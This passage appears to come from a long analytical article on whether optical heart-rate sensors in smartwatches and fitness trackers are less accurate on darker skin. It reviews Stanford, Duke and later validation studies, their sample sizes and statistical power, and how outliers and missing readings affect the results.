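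Two researchers separately matched the skin of each wrist to the von Luschan scale, which has 36 colours, and the team converted the average to a Fitzpatrick type. The mean type was 3.7 for both sexes. Men ranged from type I to V and women from I to VI, but the article does not report how many people had each type. The bell-curve method that Schipper's team used would put about two women in type VI, so some devices may have had only one wearer with type VI skin, or none.

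The volunteers sat, walked, ran and cycled while wearing up to four devices at once, with an ECG as the reference. Each exercise had an easier and a harder stage, and the team analysed only the last minute of each stage, which gave heart rate time to settle. The median error was lowest for cycling (1.8%) and highest for walking (5.5%). Across all activities, the Apple Watch had the smallest error (2.0%) and the Samsung the largest (6.8%).

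The evidence about skin comes from correlation tests, which measure how closely two quantities rise and fall together. On several devices, people with darker skin had larger errors, as did people with larger wrists or a higher BMI. But each correlation test covers only one trait. If the volunteers with darker skin also had larger wrists, skin colour could correlate with errors that wrist size had caused.

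The team also fitted a regression model that considered device, activity, intensity, sex, age, body size, skin tone and fitness together, and accounted for the similarity between repeated measurements of the same person. Seven terms were significant, but skin tone was not. The strongest was being male, with men's errors 4% higher on average. The Stanford result on skin is therefore a correlation that the fuller analysis did not confirm, and the article does not express it in bpm.

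### Duke: about nine people for each skin type

According to HCPLive's *Wearable Heart Rate Accuracy Measures Vary by Product*, the Duke team began its study because of evidence that wearables worked less well on darker skin and because manufacturers did not publish accuracy figures by skin tone. Brinnae Bent and three colleagues reported the results in *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*. They recruited 56 people, with a mean age of 25.6, and had usable data from 53. Those 53 included 7, 8, 10, 9, 9 and 10 people with skin types I to VI, respectively.

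This spread is far more even than in most validation studies. Eight of the recruits were African American, so at least 11 of the 19 people with type V or VI skin belonged to other groups.

The team tested four consumer devices (Apple Watch 4, Fitbit Charge 2, Garmin Vivosmart 3 and Xiaomi Mi Band 3) and two research devices (Empatica E4 and Biovotion Everion). Each volunteer did the same routine three times with different devices: four minutes of sitting, one of slow breathing, five of walking on a treadmill, about two of rest and one of typing. The team used an ECG patch as the reference.

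Differences between devices were much larger than differences between skin types:

| Comparison | Range of MAE at rest | Range of MAE while walking |
|---|---|---|
| Between skin types, all devices together | 8.6 bpm (type V) to 10.6 bpm (type VI) | 10.1 bpm (type III) to 14.8 bpm (type IV) |
| Between devices, all skin types together | 4.4 bpm (Apple Watch) to 16.5 bpm (Biovotion) | 4.6 bpm (Apple Watch) to 19.8 bpm (Biovotion) |

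The team used mixed-effects models, which separate the effect of a factor such as skin type from stable differences between individuals. Device and activity had highly significant effects, but skin type had no significant effect overall (p = 0.634). The effect of skin type varied significantly between devices, however, which the team traced to the Biovotion. Among the consumer devices, the share of missing readings did not differ significantly between skin types.

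The team also calculated the directional error, an average that keeps the plus and minus signs to show whether a device tends to read too high or too low. (The article treats positive values as readings that are too high, although its printed formula gives the opposite sign.) While people walked, however, this error was highest in skin type V or VI, or both, on every device except the Xiaomi. If the six devices' results were independent, chance alone would put type V or VI highest on at least five devices less than 2% of the time. But the same people wore all six, so a few volunteers with unusual readings could have produced the whole pattern, and it justifies little more than testing more people.

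The choice of outcome may have hidden some of the problem. According to the methods section, the models used the signed difference between ECG and device, and the model for skin type alone combined all the activities, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In type V, readings averaged 4.25 bpm too low at rest and 9.21 bpm too high during walking, each the largest such error of any skin type. Averaging the two conditions would make the type V readings look more accurate than they were in either.

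*Improving performance of heart rate time series classification by grouping subjects* (2023) reused the Duke data. Judging by its sample counts, about four-fifths of the readings came from the Empatica and the Biovotion, because those devices supplied a value every second. Any analysis that weights every reading equally would mostly describe these two devices, which few consumers owned.

### Colvonen's objection and the Duke team's reply

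In *Response To*, Colvonen (2021), a psychiatry researcher in San Diego, praised the Duke study's design and reporting but argued that its conclusion about skin might be misleading. One of his two main criticisms was that the study had too few people with the darkest skin, particularly if the effect of skin colour depends on other things, such as body mass, sweat, arm hair or exercise intensity. The other was that Fitzpatrick types are subjective and cover a wide range of colours. If a watch failed only on the darkest skin within type VI, an average for the whole type would hide the failure. Colvonen wanted researchers to measure skin colour with instruments instead of visual scales.

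In their reply, Bent and colleagues accepted that no study can prove there is no difference. They defended their sample size by saying they had calculated it in advance, and added that errors did not vary more among people with darker skin. They had also found no link between accuracy and weight, BMI or body fat, alone or in combination with skin tone.

They explained that one researcher had matched each volunteer's wrist to the same printed skin-colour palette, in the same room and light. This avoids some of the faults of a questionnaire about sunburn. The Fitzpatrick ratings also agreed almost perfectly with ratings on the von Luschan scale, but this is weak support because the same person made both.

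In their reply, Bent and colleagues also disclosed that they had measured skin with a hand-held spectrophotometer, which records how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. They had left the readings out of the original results because the instrument did not detect a difference even between types I and VI. They suspected faulty equipment or interference from other properties of the tissue. Colvonen was right to ask for objective measurements, but this failure shows that instruments need checking too. Mulholland and colleagues later measured skin with a colorimeter.

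### What nine people per type can show

Colvonen's point about sample size is the stronger of the two criticisms, and simple arithmetic supports it. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a study will get a significant result when a difference of a given size really exists. The usual target is 80%. For a comparison of two groups, the smallest difference that meets this target is approximately

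detectable difference = 2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

As before, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and s is the spread of errors between people. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the 5% threshold, and 0.84, which gives the 80% power. With nine people in each group and a spread of 7.5 bpm, the result is

2.8 × 7.5 × √(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 9.9 bpm

A comparison of two skin types would therefore reliably detect only a difference of about 10 bpm or more. If the real difference were 5 bpm, the study would have less than a 30% chance of detecting it.

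The calculation assumes one average error per person, a bell-shaped spread of similar width in both groups, and a single comparison planned in advance. The Duke team reported the 7.5 bpm spread for consumer devices during activity, but the spread varies by device. The detectable difference falls to about 4 bpm with the Apple Watch's spread of 3.0 bpm, and rises to about 12 bpm with the Garmin's 9.2 bpm, the widest among the consumer devices. Hung, Serwa and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, reached a similar answer when they planned a later study. They calculated that 24 people, in three skin-tone groups of eight, would be enough to detect a difference of 10 bpm with a spread of 6.8 bpm.

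The Duke team's own plan was more optimistic. They calculated that eight people per type would give 80% power to detect an effect size of 0.3, which they took from a pilot study of how much green light different skins absorb. Both the article and the reply give the accepted rate of false positives as 0.5, ten times the usual 0.05. This looks like a misprint, but seven or eight people per type is about what the standard formula gives for a rate of 0.5. At 0.05, the same effect would require about 25 people per type, or 150 in all. (This assumes that 0.3 is Cohen's f, the usual measure of effect size when researchers compare several groups.)

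Testing many pairs of groups made differences harder still to detect. The six skin types form 15 pairs, and the team compared each pair on six devices in two conditions, making 180 comparisons. To avoid false positives, they called a difference significant only if its p-value was below 0.00028. With nine people per type and a spread of 7.5 bpm, that threshold raises the smallest detectable difference to about 16 bpm.

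### Combining types or looking for a trend

Researchers can learn more from the same 53 people by combining neighbouring skin types or fitting a straight line through all six. The table uses the actual Duke group sizes and a spread of 7.5 bpm. To make the methods comparable, the last column converts each result into a difference between types I and VI, on the assumption that error rises by the same amount with each type.

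| Analysis | People | Detectable difference | Equivalent difference, type I to VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I against type VI | 7 and 10 | 10.3 bpm | 10.3 bpm |
| Types I–III against IV–VI | 25 and 28 | 5.8 bpm | 9.9 bpm |
| Types I–II against V–VI | 15 and 19 | 7.3 bpm | 9.1 bpm |
| Straight line through all types | 53 | 1.7 bpm per type | 8.6 bpm |

Combining skin types greatly reduces the smallest difference that can be detected between the two groups. But the larger groups include people with medium skin, so the real difference between them is also smaller, which cancels much of the gain. Testing for a trend makes the best use of the data if error rises steadily as skin gets darker. If error rises only with very dark skin, as Colvonen suspected, it would be better to compare the ten people with type VI skin to the other 43, which could detect a difference of about 7.4 bpm. With errors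 this variable, 53 people are too few to detect a difference of 2 or 3 bpm by any method of analysis.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

The Duke team's p-value of 0.634 means that, if skin type had no effect, chance would produce differences at least as large as theirs in about 63% of such studies. It does not mean there is a 63% chance that the devices work equally well for everyone. A study with very few people would usually get a high p-value however badly a device performed on dark skin.

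To show that two groups get similar results, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger. Suppose the limit is 5 bpm. With nine people per skin type and a spread of 7.5 bpm, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) extends about 7 bpm on either side of the observed difference. Even if the two types had the same average error in the study, a real difference of 6 bpm would still be possible.

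In the Duke study, the largest difference in MAE during walking was 4.7 bpm, between skin types III and IV, which are adjacent in the middle of the scale. Chance is a more likely explanation than pigment, because the average errors for types V and VI were no higher than for type IV. If chance can produce a difference that large between medium skin types, a real difference of the same size at the dark end of the scale would be hard to recognise.

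A non-significant difference among 53 people does not show that heart-rate monitors work equally well on all skin tones, but other publications have treated the Duke result as if it did. A review of skin optics, *Effect of skin color on optical properties*, cites the study as showing that heart-rate monitors were unaffected by skin colour, though it also mentions Colvonen's doubts. Harvard Health's *How accurate are wearable heart rate monitors?* says that watches and fitness trackers appear to be reliable across a range of skin tones.

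Small samples also distort positive results. In the example with nine people per skin type, an observed difference has to reach about 7 bpm to be significant, so if the real difference is 5 bpm, every study that detects it will overstate it. The same applies to correlations like those in the Stanford study, where each device had 40 wearers and only a fairly strong correlation could reach significance.

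### Reasons for the different results

A later paper involving the Duke group, *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data*, contrasts the ages of the devices in the two studies. Stanford used models from 2014 to 2016, and Duke used models from 2014 to 2018. Better sensors and software in the newer devices could plausibly have reduced an effect of skin colour, but this is untested because the two teams had no device model in common.

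The Stanford volunteers also exercised harder, running and cycling vigorously, while the Duke volunteers just walked until their heart rate reached about half its maximum. If dark skin causes errors mainly during vigorous exercise, as Hung and colleagues' later results suggest, the Duke team would have been less likely to see them.

Timing added noise to the Duke results because the device readings lagged behind the ECG by up to 43 seconds, and the delay sometimes changed during a recording. A watch that gives correct readings half a minute late shows a large error whenever heart rate is changing. The Duke team realigned the signals and reached the same conclusions. The Stanford team largely avoided the problem by using only the last minute of each stage.

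The most important difference is that the Stanford team tested skin tone against error one device at a time, while the Duke team mainly looked for an effect across all devices. Neither team found a significant overall effect of skin tone in its full model. The results are therefore compatible with a moderate effect on some devices or with no effect at all.

### Ten studies and a split result

Daniel Koerber and colleagues at the University of Alberta searched four medical databases for papers published up to July 2021 that reported the accuracy of consumer wearables by race or skin tone. The American College of Cardiology's *How Accurate Is Smartwatch Heart-Data?* (2022) reported that ten of the 622 papers qualified, with 469 participants in total. According to Hung and colleagues, four of the studies found lower accuracy with darker skin, four found no difference and two had mixed results.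 In one study the accuracy was similar, but the devices recorded significantly fewer data points for people with darker skin.

Koerber's team did not combine the ten studies into one estimate of the difference in bpm. Counting how many studies found a difference is a poor substitute, because a study too small to detect one counts as evidence against it. If darker skin did reduce accuracy, and each study had a 40% chance of detecting this, about four of the ten would detect it on average.

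The count is some evidence of a real effect in at least some devices. If there were none, and each study ran a single test at the 5% level, four or more of the ten would find a difference by chance only about once in a thousand times. But the studies covered 26 devices, and every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The College's announcement says that the four studies compared readings from darker-skinned people with either readings from lighter-skinned people or those from a trusted device. The second comparison can show that a watch is inaccurate on dark skin, but not that it is less accurate than on light skin.

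Koerber's team blamed the inconsistent results partly on small samples, the variety of devices and differences in how studies classified skin. HCPLive's *Wearable Tech for Cardiac Monitoring May Give Spotty, Inaccurate Data* reports that only six of the ten studies, with 293 people, gave Fitzpatrick skin-type scores, which averaged 3.5.

In the College's announcement, Koerber said that developers often build their algorithms using data from homogeneous white populations. That may be true, but the review compared the accuracy of finished devices and did not examine the cohorts used to train their algorithms, so it provides no evidence that a lack of diversity in the training data caused the errors.

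### A meta-analysis with sixteen dark-skinned people

Singh (2024), in *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, went further and pooled data from separate studies. Most of the review covers blood oxygen, with 23 studies and almost 60,000 people. Singh's team found only four usable studies of pulse rate from wearables, and one of those had a single participant. The review gives a total of 176 people for these four studies, but the sample sizes it lists add up to 139, so it may have counted some people twice.

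The team calculated the mean bias, which is the average signed difference between the wearable and the reference, and the 95% limits of agreement, the range that should contain 95% of the individual differences:

limits of agreement = mean bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

| Skin pigmentation | People | Mean bias | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 31 | −1.2 bpm | −16.0 to 13.5 bpm |
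| Medium | 129 | −0.9 bpm | −18.6 to 16.8 bpm |
| Dark | 16 | −0.6 bpm | −33.7 to 32.5 bpm |

Singh's team concluded that wearables had no statistically or clinically significant bias related to skin pigmentation. The mean biases are all close to zero, but readings that are 30 bpm too high and 30 bpm too low also average out to zero. The limits of agreement better show the error in individual readings, and they are more than twice as wide for dark skin as for light skin. The mean bias for dark skin is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from −9.4 to 8.3 bpm, which extends beyond the 5 bpm that the team had chosen as clinically important.

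The wider limits are not good evidence of an effect of skin colour either. All 16 people in the dark group came from the Duke study, whose devices included the inaccurate Biovotion. The light and medium groups also included people from the other three studies, who wore different devices, so a difference between devices could look like a difference between skin types. In the Duke study, where everyone wore the same six devices, the average error for types V and VI was far less than double that for lighter skin.

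Singh's team had 140,771 pairs of readings, 6,922 of them from the dark group, but thousands of readings from one person mostly show how well a device works for that person. For comparison, the exercise test in *Pixel Watch* (2026) had 229 participants, with skin tones from 1 to 10 on the Monk scale.

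## Four studies of newer watches: small errors, missing readings

In 2025 and 2026, four university teams published tests of devices newer than those in the Stanford and Duke studies. Hung and colleagues tested a Fitbit, Mulholland and colleagues tested three brands, and Kostrna and colleagues tested four. Icenhower, Murphy and colleagues tested a Garmin watch outdoors (*Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types*, 2025). Three of the teams found average errors of a few bpm once heart rate had settled, with little or no link to skin tone. Hung's team found a large gap during hard exercise. Mulholland's team also counted the readings that were missing or wildly wrong, and a disproportionate share came from people with dark skin.

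| Devices | Participants | Exercise | How the team recorded skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 25, types I–VI | Recumbent cycling, steadily harder | Fitzpatrick type, judged by two researchers |
| Garmin Forerunner 45 | 29, types I–VI in three groups | Walking or jogging on an outdoor track | Fitzpatrick questionnaire |
| Apple Watch Series 8, Garmin vivosmart 5, SlateSafety BAND V2 | 28, ITA from −63° to +63° | 40 minutes of cycling in four stages | Colorimeter |
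| Apple Watch Series 8, Fitbit Sense 2, Garmin Forerunner 955, Samsung Galaxy Watch 5 | 58, types III–V | 10 minutes of recumbent cycling in two-minute intervals | Fitzpatrick type, reported by the participant |

All four teams used a Polar H10 chest strap as the reference. The mean age in every cohort was between 22 and 26, so the results provide almost no evidence about older people.

### A large gap on one Fitbit

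Hung and colleagues made sure they had at least four people of each Fitzpatrick type. The volunteers pedalled with their arms relaxed at their sides, against a resistance that rose every three minutes, until they reached 80% of their heart-rate reserve (the range between resting and maximum heart rate). Once a minute, researchers noted the Fitbit and chest-strap readings at the same moment.

| Effort, as a share of heart-rate reserve | MAE, types I–II | MAE, types III–IV | MAE, types V–VI |
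|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 2.3 bpm | 3.0 bpm | 3.0 bpm |
| Below 40% | 4.3 bpm | 3.0 bpm | 6.7 bpm |
| 40–60% | 4.8 bpm | 6.0 bpm | 14.6 bpm |
| Above 60% | 3.5 bpm | 14.9 bpm | 16.5 bpm |

During hard effort, the error was 13 bpm larger for the group with the darkest skin than for the group with the lightest. A test at rest would not have found this difference. The Fitbit's readings were mostly too low, which is more dangerous for a heart patient than readings that are too high. Hung's team cite American Heart Association advice that some patients should stay about 10 bpm below the heart rate at which symptoms such as chest pain begin. A patient whose watch reads 16 bpm too low could exceed that limit without knowing it.

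A few very bad readings account for the high averages. In the group with the darkest skin, at the hardest effort, the mean absolute error across 26 readings from nine people was 16.5 bpm, with a standard deviation of 26.5. Since an absolute error cannot be negative, a spread that wide means that most readings were much better than the mean and a few were far worse. For example, 21 readings that were off by 4 bpm and five that were off by 69 would give almost the same mean and standard deviation, and all five could come from two people whose watches lost the pulse.

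The team's statistical model let average error vary between people, but not the rate at which error rose with effort. If one or two watches failed only at high effort, the model would count their repeated failures as more independent evidence than they are. The p-values below 0.001 for the hardest effort are therefore probably too small.

The groups also differed in sex and BMI. All eight people with skin types I and II were women, compared with three of the nine with types V and VI, and mean BMI was 22.4 in the lightest-skinned group and 25.5 in the darkest. Pigment is still a plausible cause, especially at moderate effort, where only the darkest group had a large error. But at the hardest effort, readings for types III and IV were almost as bad as those for types V and VI, which is hard to explain by pigment alone.

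### A Garmin that lagged for everyone

Icenhower and colleagues recruited 33 people from a college community in the south-eastern United States and obtained complete data from 29. Of those 29, five had Fitzpatrick skin types I or II, 17 had III or IV, and seven had V or VI. Each person wore two identical Garmin watches, one measuring heart rate at the wrist and the other recording the signal from a chest strap. They walked or jogged for 10 minutes at 60% of heart-rate reserve, walked gently for 10 minutes, then repeated the harder bout.

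The Garmin was least accurate when people first sped up. While heart rate was climbing in the first bout, it averaged 10.8 bpm below the chest strap and was off by more than 5 bpm for 21 of the 29 people. Once heart rate levelled off, the average difference was only 0.2 bpm. The lag during the climb was 14.4 bpm in the lightest group, 8.5 in the middle and 14.0 in the darkest, so it showed no consistent trend with skin tone. The overall test for an effect of skin type was far from significant (p = 0.68).

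This is good evidence that the lag affects everyone, but weaker evidence that skin tone has no effect. The team averaged signed differences, so errors in opposite directions could cancel, as in the Duke analysis. Averages also hide unusual individuals, and differences over the whole first bout varied far more among people with skin types V and VI (standard deviation 9.3 bpm) than in the other two groups (3.6 and 3.9 bpm).

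Two participants had extreme differences between watch and strap, and both had type V or VI skin. If skin type had nothing to do with it, the probability that both would come from a group of seven among 29 people is

(7/29) × (6/28) ≈ 5%

That is only suggestive. Removing the outlying values did not change the team's conclusions, but a test of group averages is poorly suited to showing whether rare failures are more common on dark skin. The team also found one significant correlation with skin type: during the second climb, the watch read relatively higher on darker skin. However, they tested eight phases, and eight independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time.

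### Measuring pigment instead of judging it

Mulholland and colleagues designed their study to isolate the effect of pigment. They measured ITA exactly where the devices would sit. They chose cycling because it keeps the arms fairly still, held the room at about 22 °C, and excluded people who had tattoos at the measurement sites, had high blood pressure or took medication that affects heart rate. The 28 participants wore the Apple and Garmin devices on their wrists and the SlateSafety armband, which employers use to monitor workers, on the upper arm.

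Each session had five minutes of rest, four 10-minute stages at 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the maximum heart rate expected for the person's age, and 10 minutes of recovery. The devices record at different intervals, so the team averaged all readings over 30-second periods before comparing the devices with the chest strap.

| | Apple | Garmin | SlateSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | 0.0 bpm | 0.4 bpm | 0.7 bpm |
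| 95% limits of agreement | −2.2 to 2.1 bpm | −3.6 to 4.4 bpm | −6.5 to 8.0 bpm |
| Change in MAE per degree of darker ITA | None detected (p = 0.62) | None detected (p = 0.29) | 0.011 bpm (p = 0.001) |

These are very good results, particularly for the Apple Watch. ITA predicted error only for the SlateSafety armband, for which the fitted model is

expected error = 5.160 − 0.011 × ITA − 0.022 × heart rate

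At 130 bpm, this gives an expected error of 1.75 bpm for light skin (ITA +50°) and 2.85 bpm for dark skin (ITA −50°). The 1.1 bpm difference is too small to affect most decisions about exercise, so pigment seems to have little practical effect on the accuracy of these three devices.

### Who supplied the missing readings and outliers

The accuracy figures exclude missing readings and outliers. Some Apple and Garmin workouts failed to record, probably for reasons unrelated to skin. Apart from those failures, 2% of the data from each watch and 20% of the data from the armband were missing for no known reason. The team also removed 1% of the Apple data, 2% of the Garmin data and 3% of the SlateSafety data as outliers.

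Ten of the 28 participants (36%) had dark skin (an average ITA below 10°). If skin made no difference, they would have supplied about 36% of the missing readings and outliers. To compare the rates per person, divide the dark-skinned participants' share by everybody else's, then correct for there being 18 people in one group and 10 in the other. For the Apple outliers, 61% of which came from people with dark skin, this gives

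(0.61 / 0.39) × (18 / 10) ≈ 2.8

An outlier was therefore about 2.8 times as frequent per dark-skinned participant.

| | Apple | Garmin | SlateSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned participants' share of outliers | 61% | 56% | 62% |
| Outliers per person, relative to others | 2.8 times | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Dark-skinned participants' share of unexplained missing data | 50% | 33% | 85% |
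| Unexplained missing data per person, relative to others | 1.8 times | 0.9 times | 10.2 times |

Outliers were rare on the Apple Watch, despite the large ratio between skin-tone groups. A 55-minute session yields 110 half-minute averages. The watch had 31 outliers, so about 19 came from the 1,100 averages expected from people with dark skin (1.7%) and 12 from the 1,980 expected from the others (0.6%). The difference is real in this sample, but most dark-skinned wearers would have had a good reading nearly all the time.

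The armband, however, lost a fifth of the 3,080 possible averages, or 616. If 85% of those came from the ten participants with dark skin, it lost about 48% of their data and 5% of the data from the rest. An employer using it to monitor heat strain would have had no heart rate for about half the time those ten people wore it. Mulholland and colleagues point out that users might never notice such gaps without examining the raw data.

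Accounting for missing readings also widens the armband's gap in outliers. People with dark skin had about 43 of the 69 outliers, from only about 576 available averages, a rate of 7.5%. The rate for everyone else was about 1.4%, so outliers were more than five times as common per available reading on dark skin, rather than 2.9 times.

Mulholland and colleagues believe they were the first to report missing data and outliers by skin colour. They are nearly right, but Ray and colleagues had already counted high-confidence readings by skin type, and Koerber's review included a study in which devices recorded fewer data points on darker skin.

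### How cleaning the data can hide a gap

Researchers have good reasons to remove outliers. A loose strap or mismatched clocks can produce an enormous error that has little to do with the sensor, and a few such errors can distort a statistical model. Mulholland and colleagues first inspected readings below 50 or above 200 bpm by hand and removed those that seemed wrong, then removed errors more than 3.29 standard deviations from the mean. In a bell curve, only one value in a thousand lies that far out, so outlier rates of 1% to 3% show that the devices' errors did not follow a bell curve. The errors were usually small and occasionally very large, as expected when an algorithm loses track of the pulse.

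If one group has more of those occasional failures, removing them also removes part of the difference between the groups. Suppose that the armband is typically 2 bpm off for everyone, that an outlier is 20 bpm off, and that outliers occur at the rates above:

| | Dark skin | Other skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outliers | 7.5% | 1.4% | |
| MAE with outliers | 3.35 bpm | 2.25 bpm | 1.1 bpm |
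| MAE after removing them | 2.0 bpm | 2.0 bpm | 0 |

In this example, cleaning the data removes a gap as large as the one Mulholland's model found between ITAs of +50° and −50°. The true gap for the armband could therefore be about twice the published one, or more if the outliers were larger. The same calculation adds only about 0.2 bpm for the Apple Watch, because its outliers were rare. Some of these outliers may also have been minor, since an error of 4 or 5 bpm could count as an outlier on a device that was usually accurate to within 2 bpm.

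Missing readings are harder to correct for because nobody knows what they would have been. If a device gives no reading when the signal is weak, its accuracy is tested on easier moments for a group with many gaps than for a group with few.

In *The Effect of Tattoos on Heart Rate Validity*, Navalta, Perez and colleagues (2025) put two identical Polar armbands on the same arm of each of 25 people, one over a tattoo and one over bare skin. At rest, the MAPE was 22.9% over the tattoo and within the team's 5% limit on bare skin. In nine people, the sensor over the tattoo sometimes recorded a heart rate of zero. When the team removed those 1,486 zeros, the MAPE over the tattoo fell to 4.2%.

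The arithmetic confirms that the lost readings account for the whole failure. The zeros made up about 19.6% of the data, and each counts as a 100% error:

0.196 × 100% + 0.804 × 4.2% ≈ 23%

Whether the armband passes therefore depends on how researchers treat its missing readings. If it had left blanks instead of recording zeros, it would have passed the usual analysis without anyone deciding how to treat them. Navalta and colleagues also found that darker skin predicted larger errors over the tattoo at rest and during walking, though both p-values were only just below 0.05. They found no such link during running.

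A fairer analysis would report each group's success rate next to its error, and give the error with and without outliers. The published totals in Mulholland's study are detailed enough to reconstruct roughly what happened, but most validation studies publish less detail.

### How far ten people can carry the result

The dark-skin results all come from the same ten people, however many half-minute averages they supplied. If one person's Apple Watch lost the pulse for four minutes, that person would account for eight of the 19 outliers, and excluding that person would lower the Apple Watch's ratio from 2.8 to about 1.8. The agreement between the three devices is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people wore all three, and one person's cold skin or unusual pulse wave would affect every device.

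The armband's missing data are harder to dismiss. It lost the equivalent of nearly five complete sessions from people with dark skin and less than one from everyone else. These losses could come from as few as six people, if the armband lost everything from five people with dark skin and one other person. If skin had no influence, six people drawn at random from the 28 would include at least five of the ten with dark skin only about 1.3% of the time.

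Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the cause may not be pigment. SlateSafety updated its software twice during the study, and a faulty version could have affected a run of participants who happened to have dark skin. The team had no access to the raw light signal or the algorithms, so they could not tell whether pigment had weakened the signal too much, the software had rejected usable data, or better training data would have helped.

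### Body fat as a rival explanation

An apparent effect of skin tone could be an effect of body fat. People with darker skin in a study may also be heavier, as they were in Hung's, and in simulations fat weakens the signal more than melanin does. *Synthetic photoplethysmography (PPG) of the radial artery through parallelized Monte Carlo* reports that the simulated signal deteriorated as BMI rose, even though the artery itself behaved the same way. Mulholland's participants were mostly lean, and the team's models included only ITA and heart rate.

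Kostrna and colleagues set out to vary both traits. They recruited 58 Hispanic adults at a university in Miami, 25 of them with a BMI of 30 or more. Once 33 people with a lower BMI had enrolled, the team accepted only people with obesity. Participants gripped the handles of a recumbent bike and alternated between moderate and vigorous effort every two minutes. The mean absolute error was 2.5 bpm for the Apple Watch, 2.9 for the Garmin, 3.4 for the Samsung and 3.9 for the Fitbit.

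Body fat affected the direction of the errors more than their size. Across all devices, readings averaged about 0.1 bpm too low for people with a BMI under 25 and 1.2 bpm too high for those with a BMI over 30. This difference was highly significant, but the differences in MAE (p = 0.19) and MAPE (p = 0.88) were not significant. Agreement with the chest strap over the session was also slightly worse in people with more body fat. The effect was much weaker than the simulated loss of signal might suggest, probably because the devices could still detect the pulse in a fainter signal.

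Readings for skin type V ran lower, relative to the chest strap, than those for types III and IV. MAPE was 2.9% for type III, 2.7% for type IV and 4.5% for type V. In a model that also included BMI, type V added about 1.6 percentage points to MAPE, or roughly 2 bpm at a heart rate of 120. BMI had no significant effect, so body fat does not explain the larger MAPE for type V in this cohort. But the p-value for the type V effect was about 0.05, and only four people had type V skin.

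Missing data were also more common for skin type V in this study. Each person wore four watches, which should have produced 232 person-device pairings, but the team could use 194. They lost 5 of 16 pairings for type V (31%), compared with 15% for type III and 16% for type IV. This is only weak evidence, because one person can account for four lost pairings, but it is consistent with Mulholland's result.

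The team also compared the watches' calorie estimates with measurements of the air that participants breathed. In *Body Fat, Skin Tone, and the Accuracy of Smartwatch Caloric Expenditure Estimates* (2026), Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues found that errors grew with body fat on all four brands, while skin type had no significant effect (p = 0.89). But calorie estimates are a poor test of the optical sensor. The software combines heart rate with movement and personal details, so the link with body fat could come from the formula instead.

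Removing data also changed the calorie results. The Fitbit had the smallest average bias of the four brands, 3.1 kcal, but only after the team had removed seven estimates that were more than 4.5 times the true value. With those included, its bias was 92.3 kcal, the largest of the four. The seven estimates must have been about 650 kcal too high on average, for a session with 10 minutes of cycling. Kostrna's team say the 3.1 kcal average is misleading.

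### Movement, effort and brand

Recent overviews tend to play down skin tone as a cause of heart-rate errors. *The digital divide in cardiovascular care* cites limited evidence that skin tone has no significant effect. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* puts more weight on movement, poor fit and changes in intensity, though it lists melanin as a concern.

The best support comes from studies with more varied exercise. Icenhower's team found a lag of more than 10 bpm with no obvious link to skin. In a master's thesis, *Heart rate accuracy of wearable activity monitors*, Rollins (2026) tested 44 adults at rest and while they walked, jogged, ran, climbed stairs, turned an arm crank and played active video games. This partly answers the objection that Mulholland's cyclists hardly moved their arms. Rollins measured skin tone objectively and found no effect on accuracy,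 but the effect of activity differed significantly between devices. Average errors were 8.6% for the Fitbit, 9.2% for the Garmin and 12.2% for the Empatica, each with a standard deviation larger than the average. As in Hung's study, this indicates many good readings and some very bad ones, so the failure rate in each skin group would be more informative than the average.

Brand clearly matters, and a comparison between two studies suggests that it may account for part of Hung's result. In Hung's study, the Fitbit Charge 5 was off by 14.9 bpm during hard cycling among people with skin types III and IV. Kostrna's participants, nearly all of whom had the same two skin types, also used recumbent bikes and worked at up to 95% of their maximum heart rate. Yet the Fitbit Sense 2 was off by an average of 3.9 bpm, and its errors became slightly smaller as heart rate rose. Skin type cannot explain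 this difference, which could come from the model, the fit of the watch or the position of the hands.

Even so, movement and skin tone can combine to cause errors, so it is misleading to treat them as competing explanations. Movement causes the most error when the pulse signal is weak, and pigment is one of the things that weaken it. A watch might work equally well for everyone on a bike but fail more often on dark skin during a run, because movement and pigment both contribute to the bad reading. Mulholland's team say their study cannot rule this out.

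None of the measured traits explains much of the error. In Kostrna's models, effort, body fat and skin type together accounted for 1% to 11% of the variation, depending on the device and the measure of error. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 7% to 26%. Watches work badly for particular people because of something no team has yet identified, perhaps the shape of the wrist or the strength of the pulse there.

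### What a cohort without types I, II and VI can show

Kostrna and colleagues left out skin types I, II and VI because they had a fixed budget, too few participants to fill six groups, and a local pool of volunteers who mostly had medium skin tones. The study still gives useful accuracy figures for Hispanic adults with types III and IV, compares four brands on the same people, and includes far more people with obesity than most validation studies.

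The study cannot compare light skin with dark skin because its cohort includes nobody at either end of the Fitzpatrick range. If error rose by 0.5 bpm with each Fitzpatrick type, types I and VI would differ by 2.5 bpm, but the largest difference within this cohort would be 1 bpm. Participants are also concentrated in two neighbouring types, which makes a trend even harder to see. For estimating a straight-line trend across skin types, these 58 people provide about as much information as eight people spread evenly over all six types.

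The results also can't be used to estimate error for type VI. A watch that compensates for medium skin by shining more light may reach the limit of its LEDs on very dark skin, so error could stay flat from type III to type V and then rise sharply. Kostrna's team warn against applying their findings to the missing types. The abstract of their earlier version, *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Diverse Populations*, stated that higher BMI increased MAPE, which their tests did not show. The published abstract omits that claim, and the new title specifies the group they tested, Hispanic adults with Fitzpatrick types III to V.

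## Pulse oximeters: a test that ten volunteers could satisfy

A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. Like a watch, it relies on PPG. Dark skin can make an oximeter read a percentage point or two too high nearly all the time, whereas a watch may occasionally lose the pulse.

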